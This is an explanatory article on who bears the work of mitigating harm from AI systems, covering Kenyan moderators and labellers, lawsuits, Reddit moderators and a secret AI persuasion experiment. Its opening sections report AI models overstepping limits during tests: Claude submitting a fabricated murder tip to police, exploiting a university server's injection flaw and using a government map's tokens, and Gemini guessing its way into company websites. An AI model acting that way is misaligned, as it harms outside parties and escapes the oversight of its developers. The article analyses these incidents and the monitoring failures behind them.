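# Burdens placed on users and moderators to mitigate harms from deployed AI systems

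## What mitigation work is and who does it

AI systems keep making mistakes after release, and some people use them to hurt others. Someone then has to deal with the results, such as a moderator who takes down a faked photograph, or hospital staff who find that a diagnostic program does worse on their patients than it did in the developer's tests. Few of these people helped build the system, and some never chose to use it.

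Mitigation work means detecting, checking, reporting, removing or repairing harm from an AI system. The mitigation burden is the time, money, distress or exposure to blame that this work imposes on the person who does it. Researchers on platform labour, medical devices, public administration and accident law have each described part of this burden. Much of it falls on outsiders, and people disagree about how to judge that. Some of it looks unavoidable because certain failures only appear in use, but critics reply that it also relieves developers of their own duty.

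### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia Police Department website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named a street, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI incidents, reports in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) that the web page gave no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

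Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic passage quoted by ABC News. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content for the task and did not aim to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view.

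The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide detective. *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), from Police1, a news site for police officers, describes it as "filtered out". Officials have not explained why, and it is unclear whether software or a member of staff filtered it. A spam filter would have stopped the tip with almost no human work, while a clerk reading late-night submissions would have been doing the first mitigation work in the case. Either way, nobody in the department realised what had arrived until Anthropic told them, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police then searched the site's tip records, found the submission, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

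Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Police say the company notified them on October 7, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The first date may refer to an initial message and the second to a meeting, since Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that the two sides met on October 8. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, also describes a meeting between police officials and company representatives. Anthropic went public the day after the meeting.

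The department called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine or ten to notify the police, so even same-day notification would have come more than ten weeks late. The main failure was the lack of monitoring that could spot a submission of this kind soon after it happened.

Most of the changes Anthropic made afterwards address that weakness or remove the opportunity. The company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which is the main news in Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Access stays off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also built blocking tools that stopped every disclosed case in its tests, took some public evaluations offline, dropped others, and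 began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems. It is also modifying its training, but concedes that training alone is not yet enough.

Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and the other cases it disclosed had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, since no detective saw it. But nothing at Anthropic stopped the tip, and it was kept from detectives only by something on the police side.

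The episode is a borderline case for this subject because it arose in the developer's own testing and involved no customer. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, but here the company was the model's developer, deployer and user. The case still belongs here because the form was live, and the police had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know about it. It made no difference to them whether the message came from a laboratory or a paying customer's account.

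### The people involved

Those roles usually belong to different parties. The developer is the company or group that builds an AI model and decides how to release it. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work, such as a hospital or an app maker. The user is the person who operates the system, by typing a question or giving it a task. An affected person is someone harmed by the system's output or actions, whether or not they use it.

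In Philadelphia, the people most likely to be affected were a murder victim's relatives. If detectives had followed the tip, the family might have heard about a new witness who did not exist. The department has not disclosed which murder the tip concerned, so relatives of the people listed on the site cannot tell from the department's statements whether the tip was about their case.

Three further groups do mitigation work as a job or as a regular commitment. A moderator, paid or volunteer, decides what content may stay on a platform or in a community. A data worker is paid to label, rate or test material for training or filtering AI systems. The staff on a local team test a system, adapt it and deal with its failures in the place or region where it is used. Whoever looks after the Philadelphia tip site came close to being a local team, but their department had never adopted the system whose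 failure they were handling.

One person can hold several of these roles. A nurse, for example, may use a hospital's AI tool and also sit on the committee that monitors it. People in different roles tend to see different things. A developer has records of what its models did, at least for the systems it runs itself, while a deployer knows the setting where the system is used. The user sees one output at a time, and an affected person may see only the consequence, such as a refused application or an unexpected visit from a detective.

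### Six tasks, before and after release

It helps to put the tasks in order, starting with prevention, which comes before mitigation work proper.

| Task | What it involves | When it is possible | In Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Choosing training data, limits on behaviour, and whether to release at all | Training and the release decision come only before; some limits can change later | Instructions barred purchases and logins but left forms open |
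| Detect | Noticing that the system has gone wrong | In tests before release; in real settings only after | Anthropic noticed after 72 days |
| Check | Examining a particular output before anyone relies on it | Only once the output exists | Nobody at Anthropic caught the message before the model sent it |
| Report | Telling someone who can act | Test findings before release; incidents in use only after | Anthropic told the police in October |
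| Remove | Taking an output out of circulation | Only once the output exists | The tip went to spam |
| Repair | Making good the damage to people, records or other systems | Only after the harm | The police confirmed that no investigation had used the tip |

Some decisions belong to the developer alone and come only once, most clearly whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. The choice of training material is nearly as final for the released version, though the developer can train a successor differently. Other work has to wait, because testing before release cannot check an output that does not yet exist or repair damage that has not yet happened. Developers can detect many faults before release, but a fault that depends on one hospital's scanners or one region's slang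 may stay hidden until somebody there runs into it.

The tasks don't have to happen in the table's order. In Philadelphia, removal came first, by 72 days. That protected the detectives, but it also meant the police never saw an incident they could have reported. When a person or a filter discards bad output without reporting it, the developer doesn't learn what its system has done.

Detection does not automatically lead to reporting. During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Verge. Google says the model stopped each time.

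Some repairs are outside the developer's control. In another of Anthropic's disclosures, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found an injection flaw, which lets an outsider's text run as a command, in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands. Bot Mutiny describes a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's online property map and queried the map's server directly. Anthropic can stop its models from doing such things again, but the university has to fix its own script and the local government has to cancel its own tokens. Anthropic says that it notified each government agency involved, which is useful but also gives the agencies work to do. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weak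 points.

### What counts as a burden

That job is not clearly a mitigation burden, because the university's flaw existed before Claude found it and the server's owner had good reason to fix it anyway. Mitigation burdens therefore need to be distinguished from some related kinds of work.

The burden of mitigating a harm is separate from the harm itself. Police staff spent hours in October searching tip records, which was a burden even though the tip had done little or no damage. If the tip had sent the murder inquiry in the wrong direction, that would have been a harm. A harm that nobody notices creates no mitigation burden, so a low burden is poor evidence that a system is safe.

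A legal duty to do a task is also different from the burden of doing it, which falls on whoever does the work. A company that ignores its duty to monitor a product carries no burden from monitoring. A volunteer who spends evenings deleting machine-made spam from a forum does carry a burden, even if no law requires the work.

Mitigation work is hardest to distinguish from the ordinary care that any tool needs. Chainsaws need sharpening, and police departments sorted false tips from tip lines long before chatbots existed. A workable test is to count as mitigation burden only the work that would not have been needed if the AI system had been absent, or had performed as its developer led people to expect. By that test, one more bogus message in July added almost nothing, while the records search and the meeting in October count in full. For the university, fixing the script was upkeep it already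 owed its own users, but working out what a stranger's AI model had done on the server was mitigation burden.

A weakness of this test is that a developer could make every check count as ordinary care by describing its product as unreliable in the small print. The expectation therefore has to come from the use the developer offers the tool for, and a general warning that it makes mistakes should not be decisive.

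Some people who do this work also benefit from the system. If a program saves a clerk an hour but requires ten minutes of checking, the clerk saves time overall, though the checking is still work. Someone who is affected by the program but never used it saves no time, so ten minutes spent on the same work can be a pure loss.

Of the four components, time is the easiest to count. Money covers fees, lost wages, software and paid help. Distress includes the reaction to seeing violent or degrading material and the strain of pursuing a complaint that gets no result. Exposure to blame is the chance that the person who did the work will be held responsible for a failure, even one they could do little to prevent. A detective who had acted on the Philadelphia tip might have had to explain the wasted days, even though the fabrication came from elsewhere.

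Research on bureaucracy helps to refine this list. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan sort the costs of dealing with government into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the sense of being at an official's mercy. With AI, an hour spent looking for the right place to report a fake image is a learning cost, and an hour spent assembling proof for the report is a compliance cost. A log of working time would not distinguish the two, but they call for different remedies. A visible contact address shortens the search, and a simpler form shortens the work of reporting. The scheme also separates distress caused by the material from distress caused by the procedure. A platform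 could reduce the second even where it can do little about the first.

Herd and Moynihan write mainly about people who want something from the state, such as a benefit or a vote. Their categories have no obvious place for a worker who takes the blame when a check fails, so exposure to blame stays on the list as a separate component.

Two of their broader findings do carry over, at least as hypotheses. First, burdens put people off, so some who qualify for a benefit never receive it. If reporting an AI system's failure is slow or humiliating, many people presumably won't report it, and the developer will undercount incidents. Second, burdens depend on how an institution arranges its work. Herd and Moynihan's example is Social Security, the American public pension, whose administrators record each worker's earnings, so retirees don't have to prove decades of wages. In Philadelphia, too, the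 learning cost depended on what Anthropic did. The message carried no name, and the police had no practical way to find out that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. After that, a search of their own records was enough.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about this work tend to conflate four questions: who caused the harm, who should mitigate it, who should pay for the mitigation, and who is accountable if it fails. The accountable party, who may have done none of the work, must explain the failure and accept the consequences.

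The cause in the Philadelphia case is simple. Anthropic's model sent the tip while following Anthropic's instructions. The department's form accepted the tip without a name, but a form for murder tips has good reason to allow anonymity.

Anthropic and the police had to share the work because only Anthropic had the records that tied the message to its model, and only the police had the records that showed what later happened to the message.

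This does not mean that each side should bear its own costs. City employees spent part of October clearing up after a test they had not known about, and Anthropic could in principle have paid for their time. The police demands that ABC News quotes are about safeguards and delay, not money. The cost of handling a single tip is probably too small to be worth invoicing, but for a platform with thousands of moderators, this work is one of the larger business costs.

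The police looked to the company to answer for the model's conduct, and the company chose to publish an account. Bot Mutiny reproduces a statement by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, who welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification by third parties. His point has some force, since most of what outsiders know about the model's conduct comes from the developer.

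Who can do mitigation work, who should pay for it, and who is at fault when it fails are separate questions that are often conflated. Only the police can search police records, but it takes further argument to show that they should absorb the cost or that they are at fault if the search misses something. One reasonable argument for keeping the questions together is that people take more care when their own money is at stake, but this applies to developers as well. If cities absorb the cost of stray submissions, a developer has less reason to find them within a day instead of within ten weeks.

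Responsibility is harder to assign when more parties are involved. Suppose an app maker had built a browsing assistant on the same model and a customer had asked it to help with cold cases. The developer could point to the app maker's instructions, the app maker to the model's behaviour, and the customer to both, while the police would still have the same tip records to search. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone ought to be held responsible but nobody meets the usual conditions for it. Who should do the mitigation work and who should pay for it would then depend on principles of fairness, which the parties may also disagree about.

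## Paid moderators and data workers

Moderators and data workers do mitigation work all day, often for an outsourcing firm that few users have heard of. They keep the worst material off social media, and their judgements are also used to train AI systems on what to block.

### From a person's judgement to a filter

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of web text, some of it abusive. To keep abuse out of the model's answers, developers use a classifier, a program that sorts passages into categories such as "threat" or "harmless". The classifier is trained on examples that people must first read and label.

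The developer writes instructions that define each category of harmful text, including awkward cases such as a news report that quotes a threat. Workers read passages one at a time and label them. Software then adjusts a classifier until its scores match the workers' labels as closely as possible. The developer sets the score above which a passage counts as harmful. The finished classifier can screen text before a language model is trained on it and, after the model's release, screen what users type and what the model writes back.

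A classifier that screens a chatbot's answers will still make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot writes a million answers, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It stops 9,500 harmful answers and misses 500, but it also flags 19,800 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful answers. People have to decide the doubtful cases and label new examples whenever abusers change their vocabulary.

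In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described using a moderation classifier's own scores to choose which passages to send to labellers, because harmful passages are rare in ordinary traffic. This found rare kinds of abuse much more efficiently than random sampling did. It also means that labellers see far more abuse than an ordinary user would.

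### OpenAI and Sama, 2021–22

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), by Billy Perrigo of *TIME* magazine, describes the best-known example of this labelling, which took place in Nairobi. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large operation in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

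OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling explicit text, and the workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. The most junior labellers earned a basic 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Sama instead put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and said that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70.

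All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said it offered individual and group sessions with licensed therapists. OpenAI, which decided what kind of material the workers would read, said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care.

In early 2022 Sama also collected sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project, and some of them showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted that category and blamed a miscommunication. Sama soon ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Some labellers lost their jobs, and others moved to projects that did not pay the $70 bonus.

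### Pay and conditions since then

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 but continued to label and check data for AI, with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya by 2025. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on their working conditions, gave the company 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. The 2023 score followed an initial score of zero and a round of promised reforms.

In August 2025 Sama raised its salary floor in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. That is 47% more in shillings than the basic pay of the junior OpenAI labellers, before allowing for inflation, but almost exactly what they received in dollars including their bonus for explicit material. Fairwork accepted that Sama pays more than the legal minimum but not that it pays a living wage, because the company's calculation leaves out food for workers' dependants.

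Some conditions have improved. Sama stopped using its screen-monitoring software in 2023. During the latest assessment it changed its rules so that meetings, corrections and wellness sessions count as paid time. Its illness policy now covers mental-health conditions caused by work, and it has adopted a policy on the right to join a union. But it offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for several years. Workers whose contracts have run out wait "on the bench", unpaid, to learn whether Sama will rehire them. Several told Fairwork that this keeps them from complaining.

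Sama did not give Fairwork access to its sites or approve a survey of all staff, so the assessment relies partly on interviews with 32 workers, whom Fairwork found through unions, worker groups and a public call. This sample is small and may overrepresent discontented workers. Under Fairwork's rules, a missing point means only that there wasn't enough evidence to award it. However, the findings on the pay floor and the lack of permanent contracts don't depend on who was interviewed.

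### A survey of African moderators

Distress is harder to measure than pay. The most detailed study of African moderators is *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 134 current and former moderators, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. The research team included former moderators, one of whom is a clinical psychologist.

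The survey used two standard questionnaires. CORE-10 has ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, 25 or more indicates severe distress, and the general population averages 9.9. SWEMWBS, the short Warwick-Edinburgh scale, measures well-being from 7 (lowest) to 35 (highest), and the general population averages 23.7.

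The African moderators' distress scores on CORE-10 averaged 21.9, and 55% were in the two worst categories. Their well-being scores averaged 19.8, and 52% scored low enough to suggest clinical depression. The comparison group was 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas, surveyed separately by Spence and DeMarco (2025).

| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score | Severe or moderate-to-severe distress |
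|---|---|---|---|
| All African moderators surveyed | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Moderators elsewhere (Spence and DeMarco) | 160 | 10.7 | Not reported |

Abdelkadir and colleagues present 47% as the figure for all TikTok moderators, but it matches only those who had left (16 of 34). Adding the 14 current workers in the same categories gives 30 of 78, or about 38%.

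The survey included no current Meta moderators because journalists had recently exposed Meta's secret new moderation site, and the researchers feared that the company or its contractor would be watching staff there closely. The 78% for Meta therefore covers only former moderators, and the fair comparison is with the 47% of former TikTok workers. Even that gap may have little to do with the platforms, since the platform made no significant difference when the researchers adjusted for factors such as employment, exposure to harmful content and use of medication. Adjusting for medication use is a weakness, however, since people may take medication because the job distressed them.

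Former TikTok moderators scored 3.9 points higher on distress than current ones, a statistically significant difference, but the gap in well-being was not significant. The researchers read the distress result as a sign of lasting trauma, and the interviews support this reading. Jelani, who used to moderate for Meta, described flashbacks and a fear of blood. But unemployment may explain part of the difference. Former moderators who had found other work scored about 4.1 points lower on distress than those who hadn't, roughly level with current moderators. The most distressed people may also have been the least able to find work. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

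The African average is about twice the average in other regions, but 62% of the African sample had already left moderation. Current TikTok moderators in that sample average 6.5 points above the other regions, compared with 11.2 points for the full sample. That gap is still large, but it comes from two surveys that recruited participants differently.

Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' own online groups, many of whose members are also in unions. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement could have kept others away. The scores were also self-reported. Clinical evidence exists for one group of moderators. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes court reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, who diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook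 moderators with conditions including severe post-traumatic stress disorder and named their work as the main cause. These diagnoses address the concern about self-report but not the one about selection, since they were made for a lawsuit.

### Why the researchers blame more than the content

Moderators in other regions also watch graphic material, but their scores were much better. Abdelkadir and colleagues therefore looked for causes in the job itself, and their interviewees described several problems that made the content harder to bear.

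Recruiters had advertised some of the jobs as "customer service" or "translation". Many people moved to another country before learning what the work was, and could not afford to move back. Their short-term work permits then expired while the employer was supposedly arranging longer ones. Badru, a current TikTok moderator, said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Moderators without valid permits also couldn't safely take the annual trip home that their contracts promised.

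Workers had little access to mental health support. Most were paid too little to afford outside therapists, and interviewees said that what they told the company's counsellors reached managers. Tanisha, who moderates for TikTok, worked out that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 people worked on the shift. Bogale described refreshing an empty queue to keep up a "utilisation rate", the share of time that the software recorded as active.

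These accounts plausibly explain how bad management could turn a hard job into a damaging one, but they don't show how much of the distress it causes, and the survey did not measure permits, surveillance or pay. The content may also have been worse. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Wabe, a former university science teacher who came across his friends' faces within weeks of starting at Sama. Platforms need moderators who know the language and the region, and in wartime those are the people most likely to recognise the victims. The survey did find that distress rose with exposure, by about 0.9 points for each step up a seven-step scale from rare exposure to several times a day.

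### Red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful material so that the developer can fix the weakness before an abuser finds it, whereas moderators and labellers mostly deal with material that somebody else has produced. A red-teamer might pose as a stalker asking for a victim's address, or try to get a chatbot to write abuse, rewording the request each time the system refuses.

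In *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System*, Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red-teaming with content moderation, where companies were slow to recognise the psychological harm to moderators. They want researchers to study who does the testing and under what conditions, as well as what the tests find.

Red-teamers may experience a different strain from moderators. Sachin Pendse, Darren Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers have to think and write like the people they are guarding against. They may feel responsible for the system's output because they asked for it. The paper looks for remedies in professions with similar demands. For example, actors have routines for stepping out of a disturbing role, and therapists discuss difficult cases with a supervisor.

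The argument is sensible, but it relies on analogy. Nobody has established how common serious distress is among red-teamers, and it probably varies by job. A contractor who spends weeks eliciting descriptions of child abuse faces far more distress than a salaried engineer who tests a model for software flaws.

### Contracts, secrecy and the Kenyan lawsuits

Through outsourcing, a platform can use a specialist firm to recruit speakers of many languages quickly, and can write welfare standards into the contract. Meta has said that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, according to TimesLIVE (2023). But outsourcing also legally separates the company that needs the work from the person who does it. The employment contract names the outsourcing firm, so an injured worker has to claim against that firm first. If the platform then takes its business elsewhere, the worker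 loses the job even though the platform hasn't dismissed anyone.

Non-disclosure agreements barred Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviewees from telling anyone, even their families, who their client was, where the office was or what the content showed. Odongo reports that some moderators felt unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Moderators' complaints may also fail to reach the client. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said that managers followed a visiting client representative even to the toilet to keep staff from speaking to him. Another moderator complained to client representatives and said that nothing changed.

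Courts in Kenya are deciding whether Meta can be held responsible for the treatment of moderators employed by its contractors. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for the contractor Sama, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and inadequate mental-health care. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, which summarises the BBC's report. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was closing its moderation centre, and in March a much larger group of moderators sued over the dismissals. They claim that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

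Meta has mainly argued that it is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The New York University scholar Nothias describes how the courts have responded. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, partly because it earns advertising revenue in the country. That June another judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Facebook's own software. The order was interim, so a trial could still find otherwise. Mediation failed later in 2023, and that December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead.

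Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that on April 22, 2026 the labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination. According to the petitioners, O'Hanlon stated in an affidavit that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The petitioners, now 187 people, call these statements misleading. O'Hanlon's answers bear directly on whether Meta acted as an employer. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition.

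The claims themselves remained undecided. In November 2026, four and a half years after Motaung sued, the campaign group The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Thousands of Facebook moderators in the United States had won a $52 million settlement in 2020.

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a newer case that directly concerns AI training. Former Sama workers say they labelled sexual and violent footage, some of it from Meta's smart glasses. They want the court to strike down their non-disclosure agreement, and they have submitted an exit form that bound them to silence for five years. Work schedules in the court file include 28 minutes of "well-being" time in a seven-hour shift. In the older case,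 Meta, Sama and Majorel deny wrongdoing and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

The new claims are untested, but if they are accurate, Sama's exit from content moderation in 2023 did not end its workers' exposure to such material, because labelling video for an AI system can mean watching the same things. The jobs were also no more secure. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after its Meta contract ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The company said it had tried to keep the work.

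### Does automation relieve these workers?

Many moderators want software to review the worst videos so that people don't have to. One moderator, Jelani, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that some material should never reach a person. Others wanted software to sort the queue by type and warn them what was coming. They were less keen on an existing tool that greys out parts of an image, because a moderator who can't see the whole image may miss a violation and lose accuracy marks.

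Platforms have also used automation to cut staff, though in two cases in 2025 at least some of the human work continued elsewhere. In August, TikTok put several hundred British trust-and-safety jobs at risk, a few weeks after about 150 colleagues in Berlin went on strike over similar plans. TikTok said it was relying more on AI, but it was also moving work to other European offices and outside contractors. In Barcelona, about 2,000 moderators lost their jobs when Meta's contract with the outsourcing firm Telus ended, and Meta said the work was moving to other sites.

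Users also do some of the moderation. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations and that it would generally wait for someone to report milder ones before acting. A Facebook user now usually has to see an insult and report it before Meta considers it. On some platforms, unpaid volunteers do much of the reviewing.

In Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey, former moderators without another job scored 3.7 points worse than current ones after adjustment. By the same analysis, a moderator's exposure would have to fall from several times a day to a few times a week to improve their score by the same amount. These figures are correlations and can't predict what would happen to one person, but they suggest that automation helps moderators most when they keep their jobs and are exposed less, and that it may make things worse for those who lose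 their income and counselling together. Those who remain may also get harder cases, since they handle the ones the software can't resolve.

Evidence on users' safety is thin and comes mostly from the companies. TikTok says automation handles more than 85% of its removals for rule violations. That figure covers only the videos TikTok took down, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones stayed up. Meta publishes a more useful measure, an estimate of how often people view violating content. On Facebook, violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in late 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, or two to three more views in every 10,000. Meta also reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. The period is short, and Meta had changed its policies as well as its methods, so neither result isolates the effect of replacing people with software.

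Worldwide averages can also hide failures in languages that get little attention. In a third Kenyan lawsuit, which Nothias describes, the petitioners accuse Facebook of amplifying hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and of removing them too slowly or not at all. One petitioner, the researcher Fisseha Tekle, received death threats on the platform after writing about violence by all sides. Among other things, the petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the languages and the region.

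## Volunteer moderators and open-source maintainers

Reddit, Wikipedia and much of the world's software rely on people who review other people's contributions, mostly without pay. A volunteer moderator on Reddit decides which posts stay up in a subreddit, one of the site's many self-governing forums. Anyone may read, use and propose changes to the code of an open-source program, and its maintainer decides which changes to accept and which bug reports to act on. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteers do at least $3.4 million worth of moderation a year, equal to 2.8% of the company's revenue in 2019.

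These communities used to depend on a rough balance of effort between contributors and reviewers. Writing a plausible answer about medieval taxation, or finding a fault in a stranger's code, took hours, which kept out most people who had nothing to offer. A language model can now do the writing in seconds, but a person still has to read and check the result. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source project curl, described in a talk covered in Brockmeier (2026), *Open source security in spite of AI*, how anyone can ask a chatbot to find a security problem, tell it to make the problem sound horrible, and send off the answer. The sender has little reason to stop, because the maintainer is the one who loses time.

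### Reddit moderators in 2023

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 volunteer moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Of the subreddits whose rules they had collected, 4% had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. They recruited from communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews explain why some moderators objected to it but can't show how common the objection was.

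The moderators had three kinds of concern. Nine complained about the quality of AI content, including invented citations on r/AskHistorians, where an answer that looks well researched can mislead readers more easily. Ten worried about AI's effect on social life in their forums. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, said that feeding a prompt to ChatGPT takes away the practice. Eight said AI made the forums harder to govern because it helped spammers and propagandists build convincing accounts.

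Moderators looked for "tells" to enforce their rules. Twelve watched for certain phrases or patterns in a post, and six checked whether the account's earlier posts read differently. Some relied on knowledge of the subject, like the r/museum moderator who would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. Six pasted posts into commercial detection programs, but these did badly on short texts, and one program flagged every poem on r/WritingPrompts as machine-made.

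Checking took time partly because moderators were afraid of accusing an innocent person. On r/explainlikeimfive, they might watch a suspect for a while before deciding on a ban. A moderator of r/AskHistorians pointed out that people can post AI-generated text very fast, while it is "a lot slower for people to assess it". Most of the 15 moderators still trusted their own methods. Lloyd and colleagues worry that those methods are biased against newcomers and people who write English as a second language, because other research has found such bias in detection software and in people's guesses. Nobody checked whether the moderators' decisions were correct, so their error rate is unknown.

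Some moderators thought the worst had passed. One on r/CryptoCurrency said they would have called AI content a top concern in early 2023, but that it had since "calmed down quite a bit". Seven said they saw less of it once their forum had a clear rule. Honest users may well have stopped posting it when they learned that others objected, but some users may have become better at hiding it, and moderators who count only the posts they catch can't tell which happened.

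### The r/changemyview experiment

Two of the 15 moderated r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Lloyd and colleagues recorded both as having low concern about AI. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought the moderators would cope.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Reddit's r/changemyview to test whether they could change people's minds, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The bots made more than a thousand comments, some posing as a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts.

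The moderators found out when the researchers emailed them. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the email, in which the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. A researcher had reviewed the comments before posting, so they were probably harder to spot than ordinary spam. A propagandist could also review comments before posting, and would have no reason to tell the moderators.

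The moderators then had to explain to their members what had happened. They argued that the experiment had been unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university later said that the team would not publish the results and that it would review its approval process. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers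 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Knowledge and health forums

More recently, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites and interviewed 11 for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. The more active members tended to favour strict rules and labels, or to reject AI altogether, while occasional visitors were more willing to let content compete on quality. The researchers present this pattern as tentative, but it fits the division of labour, in which visitors get quick answers and regulars have to clean up the bad ones.

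There may also be fewer regular members to do the moderating. New questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. This leaves less to review, but it also gives people fewer chances to become the experienced members moderation depends on. AI is only part of the explanation for the drop. Pang and colleagues also mention a 2023 moderators' strike over unclear AI policies and a 2024 protest over the use of members' posts as training data.

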